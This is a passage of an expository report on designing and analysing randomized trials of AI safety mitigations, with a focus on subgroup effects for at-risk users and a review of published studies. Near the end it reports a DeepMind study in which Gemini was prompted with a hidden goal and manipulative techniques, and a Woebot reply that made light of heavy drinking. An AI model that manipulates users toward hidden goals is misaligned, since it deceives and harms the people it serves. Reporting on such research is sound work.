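Chang, Middleton and Aronow (2021), in *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, fully answered Freedman's third criticism. They split the bias into parts that can be computed directly from the data and parts that can be estimated without bias, then subtracted the total. The corrected estimate is exactly unbiased in a trial of any size and has the same large-sample distribution as the uncorrected one.

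Chang and colleagues' simulations are the closest published match to a very small subgroup, with 24 people, eight of them treated, and two covariates. They chose the outcomes to make the bias large and went through all 735,471 possible treatment assignments. The results below are from one design, in which the effect varied from person to person but averaged zero.

| Estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
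|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0.58 | 91% |
| Pooled regression | −0.24 | 0.34 | 91% |
| Interacted regression | 0.03 | 0.28 | 76% |
| Interacted, corrected, ordinary interval | 0 | 0.44 | 47% |
| Interacted, corrected, recalculated interval | 0 | 0.44 | 88% |

The interacted regression had the smallest typical error, but its intervals were much too narrow. Correcting its small bias made the estimate more variable, and the ordinary interval, which ignores the extra variability, then missed the true value more than half the time. Chang and colleagues fixed most of this problem by recalculating the residuals around the corrected estimate. Adding a degrees-of-freedom correction like Bell and McCaffrey's raised coverage to 93%. Of the three problems Freedman raised, bias mattered least for getting a reliable interval.

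*Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Abadie, Ghadiri and colleagues, 2025) avoids the bias instead of correcting it. The method adjusts each person's outcome with slopes estimated from everybody else, so that no outcome influences its own adjustment. Under complete randomisation, one person's assignment slightly changes the others' chances of being assigned to each arm, and the method reweights the outcomes to account for this. The estimate is exactly unbiased and, in large trials, as precise as Lin's.

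Leaving people out makes the slopes unstable when leverage is high. In the version for coin-toss assignment, the main part of the variance multiplies each person's squared error by 1/(1 − leverage)². With 15 users and four coefficients, the average leverage is 0.27, which gives a factor of about 1.9. Abadie and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which shrinks slopes towards zero, and show how large a penalty keeps every leverage below a chosen limit, such as one half. They report coverage close to 95% in two experiments that observed the same people both with and without the treatment. The estimate is unbiased in samples of any size, but the intervals still rely on a normal approximation and on a variance estimate that is accurate only in large samples.

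Song (2026) proves in *Design-Based Finite-Sample Analysis for Regression Adjustment* that an adjusted estimate can have an interval that is valid at any sample size, like the exact intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. The proof shows that if swapping one treated person with one control person never changes the estimate much, the estimate must usually fall near its average. A separate bound limits how far that average is from the true effect. But the width of the interval depends on both potential outcomes of every person, so no company could calculate it. Song suggests some substitutes based on observed data and leaves a full version to future work.

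The result does explain why adjusted estimates in small subgroups can depend heavily on one person. Removing a person from an arm changes that arm's adjusted mean by a standardised residual times √ℓ/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is a form of leverage that tends to be higher in small subgroups. The multiplier is 0.35 when ℓ is 0.1, 1.4 when it is 0.5, and 9.5 when it is 0.9.

### Pooled or interacted when the arms are equal

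With equal arms, the interacted and pooled regressions have the same precision in large-sample theory, so the theory doesn't show which is better. Many textbooks nevertheless recommend the interacted regression as the safe default. Kelley and Wager (2026), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Regression-Adjusted Estimators in Randomized Trials*, worked out the next, smaller term in the error. They express it as the number of extra people the interacted regression needs to match the pooled one. This number approaches a constant as the trial grows.

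Either regression can be more precise. The interacted regression is slightly more precise when the covariates are normally distributed, the noise is the same for everyone and the effect varies with the covariates. The pooled regression is more precise when a covariate is skewed and people with extreme values also have noisier outcomes. With one covariate, noise proportional to the covariate's distance from its mean and the same slope in each arm, the interacted regression needs 2 × skewness² more people to reach the same precision, or 72 more for a skewness of 6. The formula exaggerates this gap in small samples with very skewed covariates, but the direction is right. Kelley and Wager mention user activity as a typical skewed covariate, and heavy users of an assistant plausibly have less predictable outcomes.

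They then measured coverage in simulated trials of 500 people in equal arms. Four of their 14 designs show the pattern.

| Design | Pooled, HC1 | Pooled, jackknife | Interacted, HC1 | Interacted, jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve covariates, effect varies little | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Very skewed covariate, effect varies little | 95.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| Skewed covariate, effect varies a lot | 84.1% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
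| Trait held by 2% of people | 94.7% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

When the effect varied little with the covariates, the pooled regression with the jackknife was the best choice. Its coverage was at least 95% in all nine such designs, and the interacted regression's mean squared error was nearly twice as large in the second row of the table. When the effect varied a lot and the covariate was skewed, no method reached 95% coverage, but the interacted regression came closer than the pooled one.

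A rare trait can cause problems for the interacted regression even with 250 people per arm. About ten people across both arms have the trait, and in 6.3% of the simulated trials one arm contained exactly one of them, who had a leverage of 1. The interacted jackknife interval had coverage of 89.9% in those trials. In another 1.3%, an arm had nobody with the trait, so the interacted regression gave no interval. The pooled regression was almost unaffected, because it needs only a few people with the trait in the two arms together. These problems are more likely among the 300 at-risk users. If 2% of them have a trait, that is six people, and 18% of draws would put exactly one of the six in one of the arms.

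Kelley and Wager assume that people are random draws from a larger population, and they warn that a design-based analysis might give different second-order results. They also study whole trials rather than subgroups, although a subgroup analysed by itself is in effect a small trial.

### A rule to fix in advance

Lin thinks the best arguments for the unadjusted difference in means are that everyone can understand it and that nobody can have picked it from a list of alternatives. With three optional covariates and two kinds of regression, a company has 15 estimates to choose from. It should therefore write down one method for each group before the draw, and report the unadjusted difference alongside the result. The following rule would be sensible for the invented trial, which has equal arms.

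| Group | Members per arm | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | Interacted regression, HC2 or HC3 |
| Known minors | about 5,000 | The same, fitted among the minors |
| At-risk users | about 150 | One or two covariates, with slopes from the weeks before the trial |
| Users in both groups | 7 or 8 | None |

The first two rows have the strongest support because their arms are large compared with the number of covariates, as Lin's theorem requires. The slopes can also be estimated from about 600 bad responses among the minors.

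For the at-risk users, the case for outside slopes rests on a proof rather than a simulation. A fixed slope can't cause bias, and the usual interval stays as valid as before. The gain will probably be small, so a company without reliable earlier data loses little by not adjusting. If it still wants to fit slopes among the 300, the pooled regression with the jackknife or HC3 is probably the better choice. In the running example, the effect varies little with history compared with the noise, which puts it well inside the range where Kelley and Wager found this combination best. If 5% of users are treated instead of half, the argument for one shared slope no longer holds, and the company should use a separate outside slope for each arm.

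Chang and colleagues found 76% coverage with 24 people and only two covariates, which is the evidence against adjustment for the 15 users. The exact intervals of Rigdon and Hudgens also need yes-or-no outcomes, which adjustment would turn into fractions.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the simulations by Lei and Ding, Chang and colleagues, and Kelley and Wager all use continuous outcomes, whereas a bad response is a yes-or-no outcome that occurs for one user in 12. Adjustment doesn't add bad responses, so an interval that was unreliable because there were only 18 of them remains unreliable after adjustment.

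A company can partly fill this gap with its own logs. It takes a past week in which the classifier was off, divides the at-risk users into two imaginary arms thousands of times, and counts how often each method's interval contains zero, which is the true effect. Lin ran a check like this on the Canadian data and called it a "sniff test". The check would show whether a method fails when outcomes are rare or leverage is high, but not whether it fails when the effect differs between users, because here the effect is zero for every user.

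## How can a trial be designed and reported so that its subgroup results hold up?

The invented trial had only 300 at-risk users, of whom 18 received a bad response, and no choice of interval or regression can change that. But before the draw, the company could have decided to enrol more at-risk users or assign them differently. It could also have committed to particular comparisons, so that nobody could later suspect it of picking the flattering ones.

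### Randomising within the subgroup

The company fixed the number of treated users but left the number of treated at-risk users to chance. It could have randomised the 300 at-risk users separately and given the classifier to exactly 150 of them. This is called stratified or blocked randomisation. Rothwell (2005), in *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials*, advises medical researchers to consider it for important subgroups. The subgroup becomes a small trial with fixed arm sizes, so the theory for whole trials applies to it directly, as Schochet notes.

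Stratifying the randomisation by subgroup barely helps in a large subgroup, because Schochet's large-sample variance for a stratified trial differs from that for an ordinary one only by a factor very close to 1. It helps more in small subgroups, where it ensures that a subgroup of five, for example, doesn't end up with an empty arm. It also always splits the 300 at-risk users evenly, so Fisher's test is valid for the average effect without the safety factor that unequal arms require.

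Subgroups that overlap need a block for each combination.

| Block | Users | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known minors at risk | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Other known minors | 9,985 | 4,993 | 4,992 |
| Other at-risk users | 285 | 143 | 142 |
| Everyone else | 189,715 | 94,857 | 94,858 |

This splits the minors, the at-risk users and the whole trial exactly in half. The effect on at-risk users is the size-weighted average of the effects in their two blocks, and an exact test must also reshuffle users within blocks. Each yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of blocks, so ten characteristics would make 1,024 blocks, many with one member or none. It therefore makes sense to block only on the few groups that the company has promised to report. A service that assigns users by hash function can still block users by randomising the listed ones in advance and assigning everyone else by hash.

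### Finding more members

If the company has millions of users, it can enrol at-risk users at a higher rate than others. Suppose it draws 3,000 at-risk users at random from its full list of flagged users. The interval for the group narrows from ±5.4 points to ±1.7, and the estimate still describes the same population. The overall average changes, because at-risk users now make up about 1.5% of the trial instead of 0.15%. To correct this, the company gives each at-risk user a tenth of the weight of other users when it calculates the overall effect.

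Lowering the detector's threshold would also enlarge the group, but mostly with people who were never in danger. The estimate would then move towards the effect on false positives.

A longer trial will record more bad responses even if it adds no users. If users had an independent 8% chance of a bad response each week without the classifier and 4% with it, their chances of at least one over four weeks would be 28% and 15%. The power to detect the effect among the 300 would rise from about 30% to about 80%. The real gain would be smaller, because bad responses tend to recur among the same people. The four-week effect is also a different quantity from the one-week effect, since by the fourth week some users will have recovered and others may have learned to avoid the classifier.

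A third option is to merge related groups. Adding the 140 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would make a group of up to 440 and narrow the interval to about ±4.4 points. But an average effect of −4 points in the merged group could mean −2 for the people with signs of suicidal planning and −8 for the others. A company that merges groups should report the effect on "users in acute distress" and not claim to know the effect on either original group.

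### Withholding a mitigation from people at risk

Every control arm leaves some people without the mitigation. If the classifier halves the rate of bad responses among at-risk users, an even split leads to 12 bad responses in the control arm and 6 in the treated arm. Giving the classifier to all 300 would have led to 12 in total, so the trial results in 6 bad responses that the company could have prevented.

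The main defence of withholding the classifier from the control arm is that the company doesn't yet know whether it helps these users. It might block a supportive reply to somebody in a crisis, or prompt them to rephrase until something worse gets through. All the other safeguards stay on in both arms, and the control users lose nothing they had the week before. This defence weakens as evidence builds that the classifier works for this group. It is also weaker than in medicine, where patients normally agree to take part, because people in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one.

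One compromise is to treat more than half of the at-risk users. The assumed rates in the table are 8% without the classifier and 4% with it.

| Treated | Control | 95% interval | Expected bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | ±5.4 points | 18 |
| 200 | 100 | ±6.0 points | 16 |
| 240 | 60 | ±7.3 points | 14.4 |
| 270 | 30 | ±10.0 points | 13.2 |
| 300 | 0 | none | 12 |

Compared with an even split, treating two thirds of the group widens the confidence interval only slightly, but treating 90% nearly doubles its width. Treating that many can also leave a control arm with only two or three expected bad responses, too few for the bell-curve approximation to be reliable. If the treated share differs between blocks, the company has to estimate the effect within each block before averaging. Otherwise the treated arm will look worse simply because it contains more high-risk people.

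Enrolling 3,000 at-risk users makes the ethical problem worse, because with an even split 1,500 of them would go without the classifier and receive about 60 bad responses that it could have prevented. A small trial isn't automatically kinder, though, because it is hard to justify leaving 150 vulnerable people without a safeguard if the trial is too small to answer the question. The company could limit the harm by switching the classifier on for control users after a week. It could also compare two versions of the classifier so that every user has one, but that would show only which version is better.

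A company may also want to stop early if the classifier is clearly working. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main reporting guideline for randomised trials in medicine, recommends planning such interim checks in advance, ideally with an independent monitoring committee. Checking the data five times with an unadjusted threshold of 0.05 raises the false-positive rate to about 19%. But even a planned check can come too early for subgroups. A fall from 8% to 4% across all users would be clear after about 1,100 people, when the trial would probably include only one or two at-risk users. A company that stops as soon as the overall result is significant will never learn how the classifier affects them, so Rothwell says stopping rules should take expected subgroup differences into account.

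### Several subgroups at once

Suppose the company reports ten non-overlapping subgroups, and the classifier has no effect in any of them. Each 95% interval includes zero in 95% of assignments. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals. With ten subgroups, each interval gets an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which makes every interval 43% wider. The interval for known minors then runs from −5.3 to −2.7 points, which still excludes zero, and the interval for at-risk users runs from −11.7 to +3.7, which includes it. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses its true effect can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the correction works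 even when subgroups overlap, and it needs no model of how they relate. The result still rests on random assignment alone, provided each interval has its stated coverage.

With only two subgroups, the intervals widen by just 14%, which is a good reason to name few. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007) warn in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* that naming many subgroups in advance does not avoid the problem of multiple testing. They distinguish a subgroup of special interest from a routine check that the effect is consistent. One trial of calcium and vitamin D examined four fracture outcomes across 15 characteristics, for a total of 60 analyses. The investigators simply noted that chance alone could produce up to three significant results.

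A correction widens the interval, so if a classifier harms one group, that group's interval is more likely to include zero and the harm is easier to miss. In a safety trial, missing a real harm may be worse than reporting a false one. Showing both the ordinary and the corrected interval would let readers weigh the two errors.

Researchers disagree about how cautious to be about subgroup analysis. The CONSORT explanation says that people often discourage it because of the high risk of spurious findings. Rothwell accepts that subgroup analyses have misled doctors, but adds, "Not doing subgroup analyses has very probably killed more people." For example, doctors rarely gave statins to elderly patients until a subgroup analysis showed that the drugs worked for them. A company that reports only a mitigation's average effect leaves similar doubt about whether it works for the most vulnerable users.

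### Testing the difference itself

Suppose the at-risk users in the invented trial had received 12 bad responses in the control arm and 10 in the treated arm, instead of 12 and 6. The estimated effect on them would be −1.3 points, with an interval from −7.2 to +4.6, while the effect on everyone else would still be a highly significant −4 points. These results would not justify reporting that the classifier works in general but not for people at risk, because the interval for at-risk users includes −4.

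As with the minors earlier, the right check is the difference between the two effects, which is 2.7 points (standard error 3.0, interval −3.2 to +8.6, p = 0.37). The trial therefore provides no real evidence that the classifier works less well for at-risk users. Even if the classifier halved everyone's rate, the effect among the 300 would not reach significance in about 70% of trials. Rothwell cites simulations of trials with a real overall benefit, in which 41% to 66% of subgroups wrongly appeared to get no benefit.

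Rothwell's best example is a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery. When patients were grouped by the day of the week they were born, the benefit was statistically significant for only three of the seven days. A test for a difference between days gave a p-value of 0.83, correctly indicating that the variation was due to chance. But when Rothwell grouped the same patients by month of birth, the test gave a p-value below 0.0001. Testing for a difference between subgroups prevents the most common error, but researchers who try enough groupings can still find a spurious difference by chance.

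A non-significant difference between subgroups does not prove that the effects are equal, because tests of differences have low power. If a trial has two subgroups of equal size, the standard error of each subgroup's effect is √2 times that of the overall effect, and the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many users as detecting the overall effect itself. When one subgroup is small, power depends mostly on the number of users in it. If the classifier did nothing for at-risk users and lowered the rate by 4 points for everyone else, the company would need about 1,450 at-risk users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

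Whether the effect differs between subgroups can also depend on the scale. If the classifier cuts bad responses from 16% to 8% among at-risk users and from 8% to 4% among others, the reduction is 4 percentage points larger for at-risk users, but the rate halves in both groups. Rothwell recommends reporting both absolute and relative reductions. Here the absolute reductions show that at-risk users gain more from the classifier, and the relative reductions show that it catches the same share of bad responses in each group.

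### What to write down before the draw

Wang and colleagues call a subgroup analysis pre-specified if the researchers planned and documented it before examining any data. The plan has to name the outcome, the baseline characteristic and the test for a difference in effect between subgroups. They checked 59 trials that reported subgroup analyses in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005 and 2006. Forty did not make clear whether any of the analyses were pre-specified, and only 16 reported testing for a difference in every subgroup analysis.

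Rothwell asks that the plan also give exact subgroup definitions and cut-off points, and state the direction and size of any difference the researchers expect. The plan for the invented trial might read: "We expect a smaller effect among at-risk users, by about 2 points, because their conversations are longer and the classifier is less accurate late in a conversation." If the trial then found a larger effect among at-risk users, readers would know to treat it as a surprise. Rothwell prefers a single outcome, usually the main one. A trial of a mitigation needs at least two, because a fall in bad responses is hard to interpret without the number of harmless replies blocked, but the company can name both in advance.

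The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist that replaces the 2010 version, asks authors to say where the trial is registered and where to find its protocol and statistical analysis plan. AI companies have no equivalent duty for A/B tests, and a company that runs hundreds of them could publish only the few with good subgroup results. If the company had to file each test's plan with an outside body before randomisation, the unpublished tests would be visible.

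If the company identifies a subgroup only after seeing the data, the finding is a reason to run another trial. Rothwell considers replication the best test of any subgroup difference.

### Borrowing strength from other users

Some statisticians think it wasteful to estimate the effect on 300 people as if nothing were known about the other 199,700. A hierarchical model assumes that the true effects in different subgroups are draws from one bell curve centred on the overall effect. Write h for the standard deviation of that curve and SE for the standard error of the subgroup's own estimate. If the overall effect is known precisely, the model's estimate is

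w × (subgroup's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (overall effect), where w = h²/(h² + SE²).

This is called shrinkage, because it pulls the subgroup's estimate towards the overall one. The pull is stronger when the subgroup or h is small. The interval's width is multiplied by √w. With 12 bad responses against 10, the results for at-risk users are as follows.

| Assumed spread of effects, h | Weight on the group's own data | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
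|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | −3.7 | −5.6 to −1.9 |
| 3 points | 50% | −2.7 | −6.8 to +1.5 |
| No limit | 100% | −1.3 | −7.2 to +4.6 |

The same 22 bad responses show a clear benefit if h is below about 2 points and no clear benefit if h is larger. A full Bayesian analysis estimates h by combining the data with a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst considers plausible. A handful of subgroups provide little information about h, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

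The narrower interval is centred on a biased estimate. If the classifier has no effect on at-risk users, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true effect of zero in about 93% of assignments with h set to 3 points, and almost never with h set to 1. Random assignment guarantees the design-based interval's coverage whatever the classifier does to these 300 people. The model's 95% is an average over hypothetical subgroups whose effects follow the assumed curve, so it doesn't guarantee any particular coverage for a subgroup far out on that curve.

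Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated drug trials of 1,000 patients with 25 overlapping subgroups. Shrinkage reduced the typical error across all subgroups in every scenario, by 25% to 43% when the effect was the same for everyone and by 8% to 13% when it varied strongly, depending on the model and the prior. In one scenario, the drug worked well overall but not at all in one subgroup. Ordinary 95% intervals contained that subgroup's true effect 95% of the time. This fell to between 82% and 93% with shrinkage models that handled one characteristic at a time, and to between 73% and 81% with "global" models that shrank all 25 subgroups together.

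That is a serious drawback for safety work, where the group that a mitigation fails matters most. But in the same simulations, shrinkage was better at finding that group. The subgroup with the worst estimate was the right one in 63% to 67% of trials with shrinkage and 51% without it, because shrinkage discounts small groups that look bad by chance.

In a lymphoma trial that Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed, the new drug cut the rate of relapse or death by 34% overall but seemed to raise it by 17% among low-risk patients, with an interval from a 37% fall to a 119% rise. Every version of shrinkage they applied instead estimated a benefit for these patients, with a reduction of between 11% and 32% depending on the model and the prior. The subgroup had only 40 events, too few to contradict the overall result, so the shrunken estimate is probably the better guess, although it is based mostly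 on data from the other patients.

These models assume that the subgroups are exchangeable, meaning that nobody had reason, before the trial, to expect a larger or smaller effect in one than in another. That is plausible for users with odd and even account numbers, but hard to defend for at-risk users, whom the company singled out because it feared that the classifier might fail them. Wolbers and colleagues allow for this by leaving a subgroup unshrunken when there is a strong prior reason to expect a different effect. Doing so for at-risk users would remove the gain in precision from the group that needs it.

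### Borrowing from outside the trial

Suppose the company has records of 3,000 similar at-risk users from the ten weeks before the trial, when the classifier was off, and 8% of them received a bad response in a week. Adding them to the control arm narrows the original interval for at-risk users from ±5.4 to ±3.3 points, so the estimate of −4 becomes significant. But this brings back the before-and-after comparison that the trial was meant to avoid. If the earlier rate was instead 10% and a model update has since lowered it to 8%, the pooled estimate will be about −5.9 points rather than −4, and the interval will not account for this error.

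D'Alessandro, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Causal Inference Approaches to Improve Power for Subgroup Analysis*, set out what borrowing data from outside a trial requires. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, people in the two sources must have the same expected outcomes under each treatment, which nobody can test directly. Each kind of person in the outside data must also have had a real chance of receiving either treatment. Their example is a trial of an antidepressant for people with schizophrenia, which only 52 patients completed. They supplemented it with a second study that had not assigned the drug at random. In that study, 29 patients had less than a 5% estimated chance of receiving it, and a few such patients can dominate a weighted analysis. D'Alessandro and colleagues propose estimators that limit this problem, but they concede that covariate adjustment within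 the trial may be preferable because the extra assumptions needed for borrowing could cause bias.

Outside data are much safer when the company uses them only for covariate adjustment, for example by estimating slopes from the weeks before the trial, because the comparison is still between randomly assigned users.

Medical regulators are becoming more open to borrowing. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, which includes examples that borrow from earlier trials or from other populations in the same trial. But a drug company has to justify its prior, define success explicitly and work out in advance how often the method would give wrong answers, according to Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

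A report on a safety mitigation should probably print the design-based interval and the shrunken estimate side by side. The design-based interval shows what the trial itself established about at-risk users, so any public claim that the classifier protects them should be based on it. The shrunken estimate is useful when the company has to act despite a wide interval, such as when deciding whether to leave the classifier on for these users while it collects more data. Wolbers and colleagues likewise recommend adding shrunken estimates to the usual subgroup charts. The company should also say which assumption would reverse the conclusion, such as an h above 2 points in the example.

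### What to report for each subgroup

Most of this list adapts guidelines from Rothwell, from Wang and colleagues, and from the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* to a mitigation in an AI assistant.

- The exact definition of the subgroup, including the version of any detector and the date on which the company froze the list, and the reason for choosing it.
- Whether the company specified the subgroup before seeing outcomes, where it lodged the plan, and how many other subgroups and outcomes it examined.
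- How it assigned the members, how many were in each arm, and how many had missing outcomes.
- The number and percentage of members with a bad response in each arm.
- The estimated effect in percentage points and as a ratio, with a design-based interval, the method behind it and any correction for multiple comparisons.
- The difference between this effect and the effect on everyone else, with its own interval.
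- Any estimate that borrows from other users or other data, with its assumptions and the point at which the conclusion would change.
- The same figures for the mitigation's costs, such as harmless replies that it blocked.

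## What have published trials reported about subgroups?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that turns on a classifier, safety prompt or warning for randomly chosen users of a deployed assistant and reports subgroup effects with design-based intervals. Companies may well have run such trials without publishing them. The closest published study randomised a safety prompt, but among paid volunteers. Other studies randomised something other than a mitigation, or compared a product before and after a change.

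### What the studies randomised

The study most like the invented trial is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its participants were 2,302 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025.

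The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. In one, people chatted about their hobbies. In the other eight, they discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the system prompt varied in three ways: how much it stressed safety, whether it asked for concrete advice, and whether it contained personal information about the user. The eight conditions covered every combination, so the comparison between the two levels of safety emphasis uses all eight, with about 1,020 people at each level.

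The trial assigned safety instructions at random. The detailed prompt told the model to give only evidence-based advice, check whether the advice could be unsafe for the particular user, refer users to experts and mention services such as suicide helplines. The minimal prompt also told the model to keep the user safe, so the trial measured the added effect of detailed safety instructions over a brief one.

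Luettgau and colleagues did not randomise their other safeguard, a live filter. In every condition, a classifier checked each reply before the participant saw it, and the model wrote a new reply if the classifier flagged the first as harmful. The trial had no control arm for the filter, so it can't show how the filter affected people's behaviour or wellbeing.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot that originally followed fixed rules. In autumn 2023, 81 US adults received a version with generative AI and 79 received a rules-based one for two weeks. The generative version's guardrails included prompt rules against diagnosing or giving medical advice, a classifier for off-topic messages and filters on the model's output. All 81 users of this version had the same guardrails, so the trial can't show what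 the guardrails contributed.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. The studies tested something like the reverse of a mitigation, because one system prompt gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Another gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group read information cards instead of using a chatbot.

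The trial measured changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and used two tasks, one involving money, to test whether people would act on their views. Comparing the two chatbot conditions shows how much the instructions matter, but a comparison of either one with the cards also captures the effect of having a conversation.

The Alibaba and hospital trials took place in real services, so their conditions were closer to those of a deployed assistant. But Alibaba randomised who supervised an AI agent and the hospital randomised access to a chatbot, so neither trial tested a safety measure.

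### Harmful replies were too rare to compare

The filter in the UK trial was a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 6,300 pieces of advice graded by professionals. In tests, it distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but the tests left out borderline cases and the professionals often disagreed with each other.

Luettgau and colleagues show the raw number of alarms only in a chart. After the study, they reviewed the flagged replies by hand and concluded that 0.09% of all the model's replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one such reply. These figures exclude any harmful replies that the filter missed.

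The researchers found no difference in harmful advice between the detailed and minimal safety prompts, and took this as a sign that prompting has limited impact on safety. The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Even if all 22 people were in the eight advice conditions, only a split of at least 17 to 5 between the two prompts would give a p-value below 0.05 on Fisher's test. A prompt that halved the risk would typically give a split of about 15 to 7, so this trial would probably have failed to detect it.

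The trial also checked for harm to individuals, and roughly 6% to 8% of people in each condition had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety two to three weeks later. A Neyman interval for the difference between the advice conditions and the hobby condition would extend about 3.4 points in each direction. Personal advice could therefore have raised or lowered the rate of deterioration by several points without the trial detecting it.

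The Woebot trial found no harmful replies to compare. Two members of the study team checked all 2,207 replies from the generative version, and none broke a guardrail. They did note four undesirable replies, including one that told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

The Woebot result of no violations in 2,207 replies is based on only 81 people, each of whom is one cluster. Even if 3.6% of all potential users would experience a violation within two weeks, a random sample of 81 would include none of them about 5% of the time. At the UK trial's rate of 0.96% without a filter, a sample of 81 would include nobody affected 46% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the guardrails prevented any violations.

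### Results for particular groups

The UK trial reports many differences between groups of participants but few differences in treatment effects. Of those who discussed health with the chatbot, 73% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 65% of those who discussed careers. Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow it. These figures don't show whether the safety prompt worked better for one group than another.

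The trial's design would have allowed estimates of subgroup effects. Participants chose health, careers or relationships before random assignment, so these choices define three baseline subgroups. People who already had symptoms of depression would form another. The paper does not report the safety prompt's effect within any of these groups. Only 22 people were affected by harmful advice, so the estimates would have been very imprecise.

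Luettgau and colleagues split one result by whether people followed the advice. On a five-point scale, followers rated the advice's value 1.09 points higher than non-followers did when the chatbot had personal information, and 0.90 points higher when it didn't. But personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The followers in the two arms may therefore have been different kinds of people, so the split is not a valid comparison of subgroup effects.

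The intervals in the UK trial are Bayesian. The researchers fitted a statistical model with weak prior assumptions and reported the narrowest range that contained 95% of the resulting probability. Using a Bayesian method makes little difference for common outcomes. Their interval for the effect of personal information on following advice is 0.2 to 8 percentage points, while Neyman's formula gives 0.3 to 7.9, with about 970 people in each group at the follow-up. The choice of model and prior matters much more for harmful advice, which affected only two or three people per condition.

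The Woebot trial had no planned comparisons with enough power, so its report gives only descriptive statistics. The trial excluded anyone who reported a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the previous year. This was a reasonable precaution with an experimental product, but it left the trial with no data on the people the guardrails were most meant to protect.

During the trial, a classifier flagged potentially concerning language from 20 of the 81 people using the generative version and 13 of the 78 using the rules-based one. The report calls these numbers consistent, but Neyman's interval for the difference runs from −5 to +21 percentage points. The company also could not treat the people it flagged as a baseline subgroup, because the version they used may have influenced what they wrote.

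The DeepMind studies have the clearest results by group. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulation differed between domains and that results differed significantly between countries. They warn that findings from one region may not hold in another. Each country had its own comparison group, so a difference in effect can't be explained just by people in one country changing their minds more readily in general. It could still reflect differences in who uses crowd-work websites in each country, or the small changes the researchers made to the tasks for each one.

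If the nine studies were equal in size and split evenly, each condition had about 370 people. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the confidence interval would extend about 7 points in each direction for one effect, and about 10 points for a difference between two countries. Samples of this size are large enough to detect large differences between whole countries, but not to study small groups within them.

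Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Trials that count bad responses, as the invented one does, therefore may not show how much harm a mitigation prevents. A classifier could halve the number of bad responses in every subgroup and still do little for the group most easily harmed by the remaining ones.

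In the hospital trial, Chen and colleagues found that the effects came mainly from the physicians whose decisions the chatbot had the most room to change. A company testing a mitigation would want the same kind of result, because it shows which subgroups account for most of the average effect.

### Evidence without random assignment

OpenAI's before-and-after comparison from October 2025 showed 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses. OpenAI broke this figure down by kind of conversation and added results from two tests on difficult conversations.

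| Kind of conversation | Fewer undesired responses in live traffic | Fewer undesired responses, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable responses in an automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% before, 97% after |

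These are subgroups of conversations, not users, and the kind that improved most is not the same in all three columns. Clinicians saw the largest improvement for self-harm and suicide. In the automated test, failures in that category fell by about 61%, the smallest improvement of the three categories. This may be partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5.

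OpenAI gave no intervals, and it gave no absolute rates for live traffic. A 65% fall could mean that undesired responses went from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The improvement is large and appears on every measure, so the new model probably responded better, but the figures don't show whether people in crisis were better off.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more specific mitigation, in which a model writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use the summary in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI introduced these summaries alongside new training for ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs.

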